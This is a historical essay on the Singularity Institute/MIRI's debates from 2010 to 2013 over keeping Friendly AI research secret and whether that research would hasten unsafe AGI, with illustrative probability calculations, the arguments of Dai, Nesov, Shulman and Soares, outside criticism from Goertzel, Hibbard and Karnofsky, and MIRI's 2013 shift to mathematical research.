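Solomonoff induction is the idealised method of prediction that AIXI uses. A non-Cartesian version would treat the reasoner as part of the world it predicts, which would help to fix the defect in AIXI that Dai had pointed to. If Dai was right, this problem, the second on the safe list, was a poor choice.

One reader objected to the third problem. He thought current approaches to AI were safe partly because nobody could write down a utility function that referred to real things in the world rather than to quantities inside a mathematical problem, and that anyone who managed it would be taking "a step towards robot apocalypse". He doubted that the institute would succeed, or that anyone competent enough to use the result would be foolish enough to do so. But he and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether work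 on the problem should be kept secret, and Muehlhauser had given no test for deciding this.

The institute had also already disclosed a good deal. An earlier overview of its research problems had compared the dangerous ones to a man-made strain of flu, but it also listed logical uncertainty and asked how to develop a decision theory that did not run into problems with Löb's theorem. The institute was therefore not hiding its interest in these subjects by 2012, though it could still have been withholding partial answers or problems that it had never mentioned.

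### Why be secret without a lead?

Shortly before the institute changed its name, two LessWrong members, one of them Kaj Sotala, published a critique of its whole plan. As they understood it, the institute would first develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI and then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They accepted that the institute led the world in the theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to think it would also be ahead in building an AGI. The AGI projects they could examine, such as the open-source OpenCog, were big and messy, and they thought a team willing to use imperfect methods would probably beat one that insisted on a perfect theory.

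People at the institute had told the critics that Friendliness research would produce design ideas useful for AGI in general, because safety had to be in the design from the start. These ideas were supposed to give the institute a decisive advantage, which explains why it would want to keep them private. The critics were unconvinced, because they expected any real AGI based on the theory to need so many compromises that it would no longer follow the mathematics closely.

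They therefore asked why the institute kept any of its research secret, since they assumed it wanted others to collaborate on safety mechanisms and use them. They agreed that a safe AGI had to be designed for safety from the start, but asked why anyone should expect the institute's own design to be ahead of the rest.

A staff member replied that the institute had to decide case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish a particular piece of research. He said many questions posed little information hazard, and the institute planned to discuss those in public. Yudkowsky was already writing the posts on open problems that Muehlhauser had proposed.

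He agreed with the critics on the second question. He said the institute's design probably wouldn't have a lead, though the institute could try to get one. It could also try to influence whoever was leading AGI research ten to forty years later, who would probably not be the current leaders. He added that Yudkowsky might disagree.

The critics said that the staff member's answers did not really address their questions. They had a point about secrecy, because he had described how the institute decided what to publish but not what it was trying to achieve by withholding things. If the institute would probably never be ahead, a secret design could not help it win, and the only remaining reason to hide a result would be that it was harmful in other people's hands.

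Yudkowsky also joined the discussion, mainly to dispute the idea of imperfect safety measures. If each rewrite an AI makes of itself carries an independent one-in-a-million chance that its goals go wrong, the chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,000, which is practically zero. He thought that people who believed they had a measure with a 40 percent chance of working had usually not looked closely enough to see that it would fail. He suspected that anyone who seriously tried to design a plug-in for safety would soon conclude that it was harder than building the surrounding AI.

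His position partly answers the critics, who wanted the institute to share its safety mechanisms, though he was not writing about secrecy here. If he was right, the institute had no separate mechanisms to share, only parts of a design for the whole AI. Those parts would be most useful to someone building an AGI, whether or not that person adopted the rest of the design.

### Danger now, or an advantage later

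The clearest reason for the secrecy came a few months later, in May 2013, in a reply to a reader's comment. Yudkowsky had published a technical post about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, and the reader enjoyed it so much that he gave MIRI five dollars. The reader wrote that he gathered MIRI considered a lot of its research too dangerous to describe in public, and that he hoped to see more of the fun problems. The reply is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, since it answers praise for his post and another reader responded by alluding to the hero of his Harry Potter fan fiction.

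The reply first rejected the phrase "a lot". As far as its writer knew, no one yet knew anything imminently dangerous. MIRI withheld some research because it wanted Friendly AI projects to build up a long-term advantage over AGI projects. Friendly AI projects could never build that advantage if they shared every line of research until it became imminently dangerous.

Preserving a lead is a different reason for secrecy from the one implied by the supervirus. If a result is dangerous now, there is a case for hiding it even if nobody at MIRI ever intends to build an AI. When immediate danger is the only concern, MIRI can examine each result separately and publish the harmless ones. To preserve a lead, it also has to hide some results that are harmless by themselves. Suppose MIRI makes ten discoveries, each of which would save any AGI builder three months. A committee that asked only about immediate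 danger would approve all ten for publication, and together they could save a competitor two and a half years.

Protecting a lead made sense only if MIRI, or another project that cared about Friendliness, intended to build an AGI and had some chance of doing it first. The critics had attacked this assumption, and the staff member had largely conceded the point. Anyone who thought a Friendly AI project had no such chance could reject this reason for secrecy and still worry about dangerous results.

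The two reasons partly overlap, because a result that is harmless in 2013 can become dangerous once somebody discovers the missing pieces, and the word "imminently" allows for that. Muehlhauser may have meant this when he compared part of the agenda to a virus. He and Yudkowsky may instead have disagreed, or he may have chosen a vivid comparison without much thought. Still, a donor who read both statements, less than a year apart, would have struggled to tell whether the institute believed it was holding anything dangerous.

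One reader doubted that a lead could last. He thought MIRI could hide small, self-contained trade secrets but not a large body of knowledge that people were still developing, especially when people and information moved around so easily. He also argued that Yudkowsky's denial was weak evidence, because someone who had found dangerous knowledge would have a motive to say that none existed. Claims to have secrets are unreliable too, since an organisation can hint at secrets it does not have.

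Much of the unpublished research may not have been kept secret deliberately. When another reader asked how much more articles like this one would cost, the answer was that $100,000 a year would probably pay for a full-time writer, if MIRI could find the right person. The obstacle was that "writing stuff up is hard", and almost never that publishing was dangerous. This fits Muehlhauser's proposal, which needed two months of Yudkowsky's time because nobody knew the open problems better than he did.

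Outsiders therefore cannot infer much from how little the institute published. An idea might have stayed in Yudkowsky's notes because it was dangerous, useful to competitors, or wrong, or because he had not found time to explain it. The meeting about the unnamed piece of research shows that the institute did weigh whether to publish particular results, but its staff member did not say what the result was. A later reader of Muehlhauser's proposal asked whether MIRI had changed its policy of self-censorship, and whether it could demonstrate this by releasing material it had once censored. Such a release would have given outsiders an example of what the institute thought worth hiding, but they still would not have known how much remained hidden.

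## Was the research worth the acceleration it might cause?

Secrecy could limit how much the research helped careless builders, but it did not settle whether the institute should do the research at all, since almost any progress on Friendly AI might bring AGI a little closer. Wei Dai pressed the institute's supporters on this question for several years. The argument about risks and benefits began around the end of 2011 with a discussion of brain scanners.

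### Brain scanners and decision theory

The Future of Humanity Institute was studying whether AGI would be more or less likely, and more or less survivable, if whole brain emulation came first. It asked LessWrong readers for ideas in *Will the emulations save us from the robots*, and they soon began arguing about whether anyone should try to speed up emulation.

Many people around the Singularity Institute hoped that emulations would come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) mentioned an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. One advantage she saw was that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose carefully whose brain to copy.

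But someone could hope for emulations and still oppose funding work to speed them up. According to one commenter, apparently Carl Shulman, who had written with Salamon about emulation as a platform for safe AGI, Yudkowsky thought a faithful copy of a particular person would be safer than whatever AI people would otherwise build. But the neuroscience needed to make one would probably lead to a brain-inspired AI or a crude emulation first, just as engineers built aeroplanes before machines that flap like birds. Faster neuroscience would also leave less time for safety work to grow. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Summit similarly thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate that work.

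This was the acceleration concern applied to neuroscience, and Dai asked why the institute did not apply it to its own research. The institute was supporting research associates who worked mainly on decision theory, and he asked why it would push that field but not neuroimaging, the technology for scanning brains. He could see a case for neuroimaging, because if excellent scans were available before computers could simulate a brain, nobody would be tempted to start with a poor scan.

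Shulman answered that better scanners would help every emulation project, not especially the careful ones. He expected decision theory to help careful AI projects much more than careless ones. An AI with a faulty decision theory might still work, but an AI that people could trust with great power ought to have a correct one. According to Shulman, Yudkowsky thought decision theory had one of the best ratios of benefit for Friendly AI to benefit for harmful AI among the problems relevant to Friendly AI. Work on it also let the institute demonstrate technical skill and gave potential recruits something to practise on.

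Dai replied that decision theory research might do more harm than good even if it heavily favoured Friendly AI. Suppose it made Friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. If Friendly AI had very little chance to begin with, the added risk of unfriendly AI could still outweigh the benefit.

### How a tenfold improvement can do harm

Dai gave only the two multipliers, and nobody in the thread worked through the example. The calculation below illustrates it with invented numbers.

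Let F be the chance that Friendly AI comes first, and U the chance that unfriendly AI does. In the remaining futures neither comes first, perhaps because emulations arrive before either, because people find a way to make humans much more intelligent, or because governments stop AI development. Let g be the chance that one of these remaining futures ends well. If Friendly AI always ends well and unfriendly AI never does, the chance of a good outcome without the research is

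F + g(1 − F − U)

With the research it is

10F + g(1 − 10F − 1.1U)

Subtracting one from the other gives the change that the research makes:

9(1 − g)F − 0.1gU

The first term is the gain from making Friendly AI more likely. It contains the factor (1 − g) because some of the futures that now have Friendly AI would have ended well without it. The second term is the loss. The research leads to unfriendly AI in an extra 0.1U of the possible futures, and a share g of those would otherwise have ended well.

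If U and g are both 0.5 and F is 0.001, the change is −0.0205, so the research reduces the chance of a good outcome by about two percentage points. If F is instead 0.01, the change is +0.020, and the research is worth doing. The research breaks even when F is about 0.0056, or one chance in 180.

The multipliers are misleading because they apply to very different starting points. Multiplying one in a thousand by ten adds 0.9 of a percentage point to the chance of Friendly AI. Multiplying 50 percent by 1.1 adds five points to the chance of unfriendly AI. More generally, research of this kind is worthwhile if

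(points added to Friendly AI) ÷ (points added to unfriendly AI) > g ÷ (1 − g)

When g is 0.5, the research must add at least as many points to Friendly AI as to unfriendly AI. It must add at least nine times as many when g is 0.9, but only a ninth as many when g is 0.1.

A project can help safety proportionately far more than it helps capabilities and still be a mistake, so following differential intellectual progress by checking only that proportion isn't enough. A researcher also has to consider how likely the safety plan is to succeed at all, and what else might go well if there were more time.

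The formula is crude. It holds g fixed, although research on Friendly AI might change how people deal with emulations or with each other. It also treats a catastrophe ten years from now as no worse than one in fifty years. Both points mattered in later arguments.

### How small was the chance?

Shulman accepted that Dai's conclusion would follow from Dai's beliefs that a Friendly AI programme had almost no chance of leading to safe AI and that decision theory was central to building AI. But he remarked that a 10 percent boost would mean decision theory was pretty central, which most of the people involved doubted.

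The result depends heavily on the size of the boost. If decision theory makes unfriendly AI only 1 percent more likely, with F at 0.001 and the other numbers unchanged, the research's benefit is 0.45 of a percentage point and its harm is 0.25, so it is worthwhile even though Friendly AI remains unlikely. It stops being worthwhile at a boost of about 1.8 percent. Nobody could have measured the effect of decision theory on AGI that accurately.

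Dai thought Friendly AI had very little chance of success, though he was less sure about decision theory. Friendly AI's builders would have to solve seemingly impossible problems, such as ethics and consciousness, within a few decades. They would then have to fit the solutions into an AGI design, verify the design, avoid any bugs that affected its friendliness, and finish before the other projects. If each of these five steps had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the plan would have one chance in 243, which is below the break-even point in the example. At one in two, it would have one chance in 32, comfortably above that point. Two people who agreed on every other number could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one was slightly more hopeful about each step.

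The workshop participants were more hopeful than Dai. Their estimates put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI built from scratch, Friendly or not, came before emulation. Dai noticed how large the gap was and asked whether he should move towards their figure or they towards his. He also wondered whether they had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure but leaves out everything else people care about.

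If the workshop's figure referred only to Friendly AI, and U were still 0.5, F would be about 0.08. The research could not then multiply F by ten, because the probabilities would add up to more than one, but a much smaller increase would be enough to justify it. If g were 0.5 and the research made unfriendly AI a tenth more likely, it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of Friendly AI from 8 percent to just over 13. By the workshop report's own account, the way the estimates were gathered had many shortcomings, so the 14 percent is weak evidence. It does show that Dai's near-zero figure was unusually low even among people who worried about AI.

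Shulman also argued that work on decision theory would bring talented people to AI safety, whether or not its results were ever used in an AI. Those people might later help in other ways, for instance by making an emulation project safer, which would increase g in the formula. To cancel out the two-point loss in the example with F at 0.001, they would have to raise g from 50 percent to nearly 55. That is a lot to expect from a few decision theorists, though they could also make up some of the loss by improving the chance of Friendly AI itself. Dai answered that publication might attract people who liked the mathematics and forgot about the risk.

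Even on Dai's assumptions, Shulman would have preferred to build up flexible resources and the ability to analyse such questions rather than push neuroimaging. Dai agreed, but he could not understand why the institute did not demand a similar level of analysis before it pushed decision theory. Shulman had told him that the two institutes had spent person-months, but not person-years, on whether to promote the technologies behind emulation. Shulman could offer only the general impression of the people involved as evidence of decision theory's importance, and he suggested that Dai discuss his estimate with Yudkowsky and the others.

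Dai's complaint was fair. The institute was relaxed about decision theory, which its own associates enjoyed working on, but cautious about scanners, which other people would build. An organisation is likely to judge its own research too generously, though the institute may still have been right about decision theory.

### Sooner, or more often?

In March 2012 Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor interested in decision theory, defended the research. He agreed with Dai that the chance of building a Friendly AI was tiny, and he accepted that research on it might increase the risk of unfriendly AI within any given number of years. But he thought it reduced the risk that nobody would ever build a Friendly AI. He remembered putting that risk at something like 95 percent if people did the research before emulation arrived and 97 percent if they did not.

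He reasoned that avoiding catastrophe for a while does not make the world safe. A world that gets through this decade can still build an unfriendly AI in the next, whereas a working Friendly AI would end the danger permanently. If a catastrophe is coming anyway, hastening it does not make it more likely, and may be worthwhile for a small chance of avoiding it altogether.

An invented example shows how Nesov's two claims can both be true. Suppose that in each decade, until one of them arrives, unfriendly AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving and Friendly AI has a 1 percent chance. The probability that Friendly AI arrives first is 1/31, or about 3 percent. If research raises the two chances to 33 percent and 1.8 percent, a catastrophe in the coming decade becomes more likely, but the probability that Friendly AI arrives first also rises, to 1.8/34.8, or about 5 percent.

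Dai objected that Nesov was considering only one way to get a good outcome. Open research would make unfriendly AI more likely to come first, reducing the chance that emulations or more intelligent humans arrived in time to handle AI well. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance in each decade that one of these arrives and ends the race, and that three-quarters of those futures go well. Without the research, the chance of a good outcome is 16/51, or 31.4 percent. With the research, it falls to 16.8/54.8, or 30.7 percent.

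Nesov agreed that this would matter if people had a good chance of dealing with AI after emulation or enhancement, which he called the "second round". It would then be better to sacrifice the early attempt to improve the later one's prospects. But he thought the later attempt also had only a tiny chance of success. If one in ten of those futures goes well, instead of three-quarters, the same research raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 5.9 percent to 6.9 percent.

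Another commenter distrusted this reasoning. He argued that long-term effects are hard to predict, so nobody should accept a more predictable short-term loss for a long-term benefit. He wanted the researchers to stop until their discussion with Dai and anyone else who had reservations reached agreement, or at least a natural stopping point. He admitted that a strong emotional reaction lay behind the comment, but his distrust was reasonable where the numbers were concerned. Nesov's whole case depended on a difference of two percentage points between figures he was quoting from memory, and a small error in either could erase the benefit. But the short-term loss was also a guess, because nobody had shown that decision theory would bring unfriendly AI closer.

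### Would anyone use the extra time well?

The disagreement now depended on what people would do with emulations. Dai thought a careful group would have a better chance of winning a race to emulation than a race to AGI. Friendly AI is much harder to build than AGI, so a careful AI project needs far more resources than its careless competitors. He expected the race to emulation to be fairer, so a small lead might be enough to win. The winner would also have no strong reason to hurry on to AGI and could take time to think.

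Shulman had been less optimistic about this in the earlier thread. A careful emulation project has to wait for faithful scans, while a careless one can go ahead with crude scans or use brain research to build an AI. Careful projects are therefore at a disadvantage in this race too, though perhaps a smaller one.

Without emulation, Nesov expected researchers to have perhaps 50 to 80 years to work on Friendly AI. He granted that emulated researchers might run much faster than living ones, so a group that dominated the technology could in theory spend thousands of subjective years on the problem. But other groups would use emulated researchers to build AGI, and Nesov thought that getting ahead of all of them was no more likely than solving Friendly AI beforehand. Even a dominant group might rush into AGI out of "natural stupidity". He saw this as another reason to develop some theory early,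 because a respectable theory of the dangers might persuade that group to wait.

Nesov also argued for trying early, in case Friendly AI turned out to be feasible, because nobody knew how hard AGI would be. If AGI was easy, he thought, somebody would probably build it before emulation arrived, and only early research on Friendly AI could help. If AGI was hard, Friendly AI would be hard too, and most of the hope would lie in the period after emulation.

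This is a reasonable gamble if the research does little damage in the case where AGI is hard. Dai feared that it would do damage in that case, because publishing a better decision theory could make AGI easier to build and leave less time for the later attempt, which depended on that time.

Stuart Armstrong was also pessimistic about Friendly AI but drew a different conclusion. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the introduction to Muehlhauser's series on strategy, Armstrong said Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. He wanted to explore several alternatives, including emulation and oracles, the question-answering AIs that Dai distrusted. He thought these were less likely to work than Friendly AI, but that someone was more likely to be able to carry them out.

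Nesov could not see how a method less likely to work could be worth more. Another reader replied that an interstellar society with wormholes would be better than a sandwich, but he was still going to make the sandwich. His point seems to have been that a less reliable method can be worth more if people are more likely to complete it. Suppose one plan is certain to work once complete, but people have only a 0.1% chance of completing it. A plan they have a 10% chance of completing, and that then has a 5% chance of working, is five times as likely to succeed.

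Armstrong nevertheless saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most open problems, given how much people had already published. Someone could therefore doubt Friendly AI without sharing Dai's caution about research. Dai also believed that the results might be useful to the wrong people and that the important ones were not yet widely known.

### Stop, work quietly, or decide later

Dai said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. The only safe subjects he could see within Friendly AI were ethics and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He admitted that these were "not really things you can throw resources at".

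Nesov objected that nobody could separate decision theory from the rest of Friendly AI theory. In his experience, thinking about decisions had helped clarify what beliefs and preferences are, and how an AI might learn what people want. If everyone stopped developing the theory, he wrote, "we lose automatically". Dai answered that he was proposing a delay until emulation or intelligence amplification arrived, or was close enough that unfriendly AI was no longer likely to come first. He would also stop waiting if it became clear that AI built from scratch was much easier than either, since people would then have to attempt Friendly AI directly.

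Nesov and Dai also disagreed about how much difference a few researchers could make. Nesov thought that if a handful of people gave up decision theory, almost everyone who might make progress towards unfriendly AI would carry on as before. Dai replied that their small group seemed to include a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so the subject might hardly advance if they stopped. He added that people who were trying to make AIXI practical did not seem to realise that its decision theory was faulty, so they were unlikely to fix it soon without help.

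Working without publishing was a possible compromise. Nesov expected secrecy to become necessary eventually, but he thought the community was still too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to pose much risk. He therefore planned for open research first and a closed project later. Dai expected leaks and thought secret work might still do more harm than good. He also thought secrecy would remove many of the benefits of working on decision theory, so a researcher might do better to choose another subject. His own time, he thought, might be better spent on strategy and metaphilosophy.

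He also questioned whether the closed project would ever begin. The institute might decide against having unenhanced humans build a Friendly AI, in which case the open stage could help its competitors without leading to a closed project. Nesov answered that everyone would know more later, so they should put off the decision as long as waiting did little harm. He could not rule out that somebody would find a definition of human preferences simple enough to put into an AI before emulation arrived. Work on decision theory might produce such a definition or show that the idea was naive, which would at least be a useful warning to whoever led the race to emulation.

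Researchers can publish a withheld result later, when they know more, but they cannot take back a published one, which favours Dai's position. Nesov could reply that years spent waiting would be lost too, since the closed project depended on open research for its recruits. Which loss is worse depends again on how likely the closed project was to succeed.

### Soares's answer

Dai kept raising the question after the institute became MIRI, including in 2013, when it was organising research workshops. He received an unusually direct answer from Nate Soares, who took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I am Nate Soares AMA* on 11 June 2015, ten days after becoming MIRI's executive director. Dai told him that it was easy to imagine MIRI's work being irrelevant, because ordinary AI research might succeed through trial and error or by copying the brain, or doing harm by giving other people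 ideas for an unfriendly AI. He asked how Soares decided whether the work's overall effect was good.

Soares (2015) called this a tough question and said he could see only two ways for things to go well. One was to build from scratch a safe AGI powerful enough to prevent intelligence explosions in unsafe systems. The other was massive global coordination, so that humanity could either proceed slowly or go straight to emulation without anyone first building a brain-inspired AI. Both looked hard to him, but safe AGI looked slightly more promising.

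He then argued that, without such efforts, almost all possible futures led to unfriendly AI. If MIRI's research helped somebody build an unfriendly AI, it would mostly hasten a loss that would have happened anyway, and would seldom turn a win into a loss. The research also seemed necessary for building a safe AGI, so it created some wins and brought some losses forward, which seemed to him "a fair trade".

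In terms of the formula, Soares described a world where g is close to zero. The loss term, 0.1gU, then almost disappears, leaving a change close to 9F, which is positive however small F is. Dai's view depends on other routes having a good chance if people have time to reach them. The table gives the change in the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points, when U is 0.5 and the research has Dai's multipliers of 10 and 1.1.

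| Chance that the remaining futures end well (g) | F = 0.001 | F = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | +9.0 |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | +7.6 |
| 0.5 | −2.1 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −4.4 | −3.6 |

Soares ranked coordination only slightly behind safe AGI among the possible routes, and said he strongly supported any attempt to make it more likely to succeed. His conclusion still holds if the research is effective enough. Suppose the two routes have equal and separate chances. Research that more than doubled the chance of safe AGI would then be worthwhile even if it eliminated any chance of coordination. Research that improved the chance of safe AGI by only a tenth would not be worthwhile unless it did very little damage to coordination.

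Bringing losses forward also does harm in itself. If an unfriendly AI is certain to kill everyone in twenty years, a person who would otherwise live another forty has only twenty left. If MIRI's research gives her a 1 percent chance of living the full forty but otherwise brings the catastrophe forward to year ten, her expected remaining life falls from 20 years to 10.3. Soares's trade looks fair mainly to somebody who gives great weight to the people who would live after a success, or who expects a Friendly AI to extend life enormously.

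He wrote that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty was quite likely to bring AGI closer. But he would rather have ten years until AGI, with practical systems built on a decade of formal work, than twenty years in which developers spent nineteen on makeshift methods and one on patches. He described the possibility of improving AI capabilities as something that had to be accepted to keep the route to safe AGI open.

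The comparison is less favourable to MIRI than it looks, because it changes both the time available and the quality of the foundations, setting ten years with good foundations against twenty with poor ones. Dai would presumably have preferred twenty years with good foundations, which might be possible if researchers kept the theory private or published it only when builders needed it. Soares could answer that a theory known to a few people would have little influence on practical systems, and that, as Yudkowsky had argued, safety patches added at the end would fail. But losing ten years would also hurt the attempt at global coordination, since governments need time to negotiate, and Soares left that harm out of the comparison.

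Soares also relied on some rules of thumb. He thought the best way to find out which problems are real is to start solving the ones that seem real, and that somebody who sees a big fire should try to put it out without worrying too much about starting worse fires elsewhere. The second rule assumes that the research would reduce the danger rather than add to it, which is what Dai was asking about.

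Dai still puts a high value on time. In a more recent discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, another participant suggested that a pause in AI development might be ten times as beneficial if it came when AI was capable enough to help solve the remaining problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early one could set a precedent and build institutions for a later one, and could also lead to AI systems that were better aligned and more useful in the areas people cared about. If so, people can improve the chance that other routes end well, and research that shortens the time available may do more harm than a formula with a fixed g suggests.

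## What did secrecy cost, and why did MIRI publish more from 2013?

Dai could argue with the institute's supporters about decision theory because much of the theory was already on LessWrong. Outsiders who wanted to judge the institute as a whole had much less information, and some complained publicly.

### Complaints from outside

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project and had once been the institute's director of research, published a blog essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it Friendly would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AGI mattered, but despite years of contact with the institute he had never found a clear written argument for this conclusion, so he had to piece one together himself before he could dispute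 it. He also expected people to learn more about AI ethics from building and studying early AGI systems than from theory alone.

MIRI (2013) later conceded part of this, writing in an account of its strategy for that year that some strategic research had previously been available only in conversation with experts or in disorganised sources such as mailing-list archives. It counted writing this material up as a kind of research and gave Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey as an example. Secrecy was probably not why the material had gone without a write-up, since a general argument that AGI is dangerous does not help anyone design a better one, and the institute had good reason to want people to read it.

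Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in his 2008 paper "Open Source AI" that AI designs should be open for ethical reasons. He expected very intelligent machines to change society greatly, and thought the public should therefore know how they worked and have a say in what they did. The concern about acceleration counts against openness, since careless builders can read an open design too. But Hibbard had identified a danger of secrecy that remains even if a secret team succeeds, because everyone else then has to live with choices they had no chance to examine.

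In spring 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was considering whether the institute might deserve donations. He discussed it by phone and email for six weeks with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute and a programmer who had helped create Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any specific papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research output, and said that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

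Karnofsky was struggling to evaluate the team. He saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people who meant to innovate in AI. He suggested that if they had unique insights, they should be able to turn some of them into products in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation. This would bring in money and prestige and give them a hard test to measure themselves against. Tallinn compared the suggestion to requiring that the cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. As someone who had been programming for most of his life, he vouched for the team's intelligence.

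Karnofsky's test would have suited an organisation with secrets, although secrecy did not come up in the exchange. A company can demonstrate its skill by selling a translation program without explaining how the program works. But an unusually good translation program is an advance in AI capabilities, and other people would try to imitate it. An institute worried about speeding up AGI therefore had a reason to refuse the test, which left it with no obvious way to prove its competence to strangers.

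Karnofsky also doubted that the research would ever matter, because he thought that by the time anyone could build an AGI, narrow AI tools would be able to redo the institute's work far more efficiently. If so, the institute had little worth hiding, and its research would do little to help anyone, including AGI builders. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that the steps they thought would defuse it were the most likely to set it off.

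A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's claims were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might increase the risk of a catastrophe. GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence as an organisation, or incorrect for reasons the institute had never explained in clear written arguments. He said he was working on both problems. The institute believed it had answers to the incorrect complaints but could not expect a critic to know them.

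### What the institute lost

The most serious harm was that nobody outside could check the work. Tallinn based his reassurance on having met the researchers, and a donor who had not met them could only trust him. The researchers needed outside checks too. Dai pointed out that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked very good at some point and then turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He did not see how a Friendly AI team could become confident enough in new ideas of the same kind to treat them as final. Anyone who noticed a flaw in the earlier ideas could point it out, but a closed team would have to find its own mistakes, with only one chance to do so before it switched the AI on.

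Recruitment had also been slow. Yudkowsky had spent years writing for blogs, partly to attract a larger team, but a LessWrong reader remarked that this had apparently not brought the institute any full-time Friendly AI researchers. Once MIRI advertised its workshops, it found candidates quickly. Between June and the end of 2013, it received 227 serious applications and judged 60 of them promising. Of these applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of them. Nate Soares, who later became executive director, prepared for his first workshop with textbooks from a reading list that MIRI had put online in March. Comparing the two periods overstates the effect of secrecy, because the institute had earlier spent most of its effort on outreach rather than research and so had less to offer a mathematician.

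Publishing did not immediately give MIRI much academic standing. Of the 35 researchers who came to its workshops in 2013, 15 had a doctorate and 3 held a faculty post at the level of assistant professor or above. Almost all were under thirty. The leading researchers Muehlhauser hoped to work with most often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to spend. Secrecy had probably made this worse, because private notes can remain informal for years when their author knows what they mean.

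The loss of strategic reasoning is the best documented effect of secrecy, because Muehlhauser and Dai argued about it on LessWrong in the late summer of 2013. Muehlhauser said that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman had known for at least five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Dai asked whether it was just him or whether this was crazy, since it would mean that only two or three people had thought deeply about how to make superintelligence turn out well, and that nobody else could review their conclusions. He thought this was bad even for MIRI's own strategy.

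Muehlhauser shared the frustration. Since joining in April 2011, he had tried many ways to get these ideas written down. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not have made them write faster, and that paying other people to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed except when he did the writing himself. The main reasons he gave were that there was too much to write, that other projects often seemed more valuable, and that people sometimes hesitated to put their names to half-finished reasoning. He did not list the danger of publication among them.

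The institute therefore had many of the disadvantages of secrecy without having chosen to keep most things secret. It also spent time on matters that had nothing to do with AI. According to notes from an interview with its staff, Karnofsky (2011) asked for a list of everything the institute was doing. The first item was a plan by Michael Vassar, then its president, for a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet. Lifting every restriction on publication would not have produced many papers while the researchers were working on other things.

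### The turn to mathematics

In the first three months of 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI decided to do less public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. By then it had sold the Summit, and a separate organisation had taken over its rationality training. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre for existential risk at Cambridge were increasing their own outreach, with the prestige of their universities behind them.

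MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. A philosophy problem, such as how to extrapolate human values, was still too confusing to state precisely. The Löbian obstacle was a mathematics problem because researchers could state it mathematically. MIRI hoped to gradually turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems, much as Claude Shannon had turned vague questions about information into a mathematical theory.

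MIRI gave three reasons for preferring mathematics to research on strategy. First, few people could do good strategic work, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because so much of the earlier analysis was unwritten. Second, MIRI had an advantage in the technical side of Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. Third, academics would take up a precise mathematical problem more readily than an interdisciplinary argument full of debatable assumptions. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

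None of these reasons concerns secrecy, and MIRI did not say that Karnofsky or any other critic caused the change. Karnofsky's criticism may have had some influence, since Muehlhauser had promised only months earlier to deal with it. But Karnofsky had not asked for mathematical logic. When he and Muehlhauser next discussed strategy at length, he wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who actually worked on AI.

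Muehlhauser also thought that somebody needed to start making technical progress, because nobody else would. He expected that only people trying to solve the technical questions could answer some of the strategic ones. His example was the question of how similar designs for a Friendly AI are to designs for an AI that would be worse than one indifferent to people. He did not expect to find that out "from a philosopher's chair".

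MIRI already had a promising result from November 2012, when four researchers met for a week and found a way around a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Tarski showed that a language strong enough for arithmetic cannot contain a correct definition of its own truth, because one could then write a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. Paul Christiano and the others replaced truth with probability. A system can hold accurate beliefs about the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences, as long as some margin of error is allowed, however small. Christiano attributed the impossibility to demanding infinite precision, an interpretation that intrigued Yudkowsky.

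Five more workshops followed in 2013. The first, in April, lasted three weeks, and its twelve participants tried as many problems as they could to see which ones they could make progress on. They did further work on probability and the Löbian obstacle, and made progress on "robust cooperation", in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate when each can prove that the other will. The other four workshops lasted a week each, and the one in December led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous thirteen years combined.

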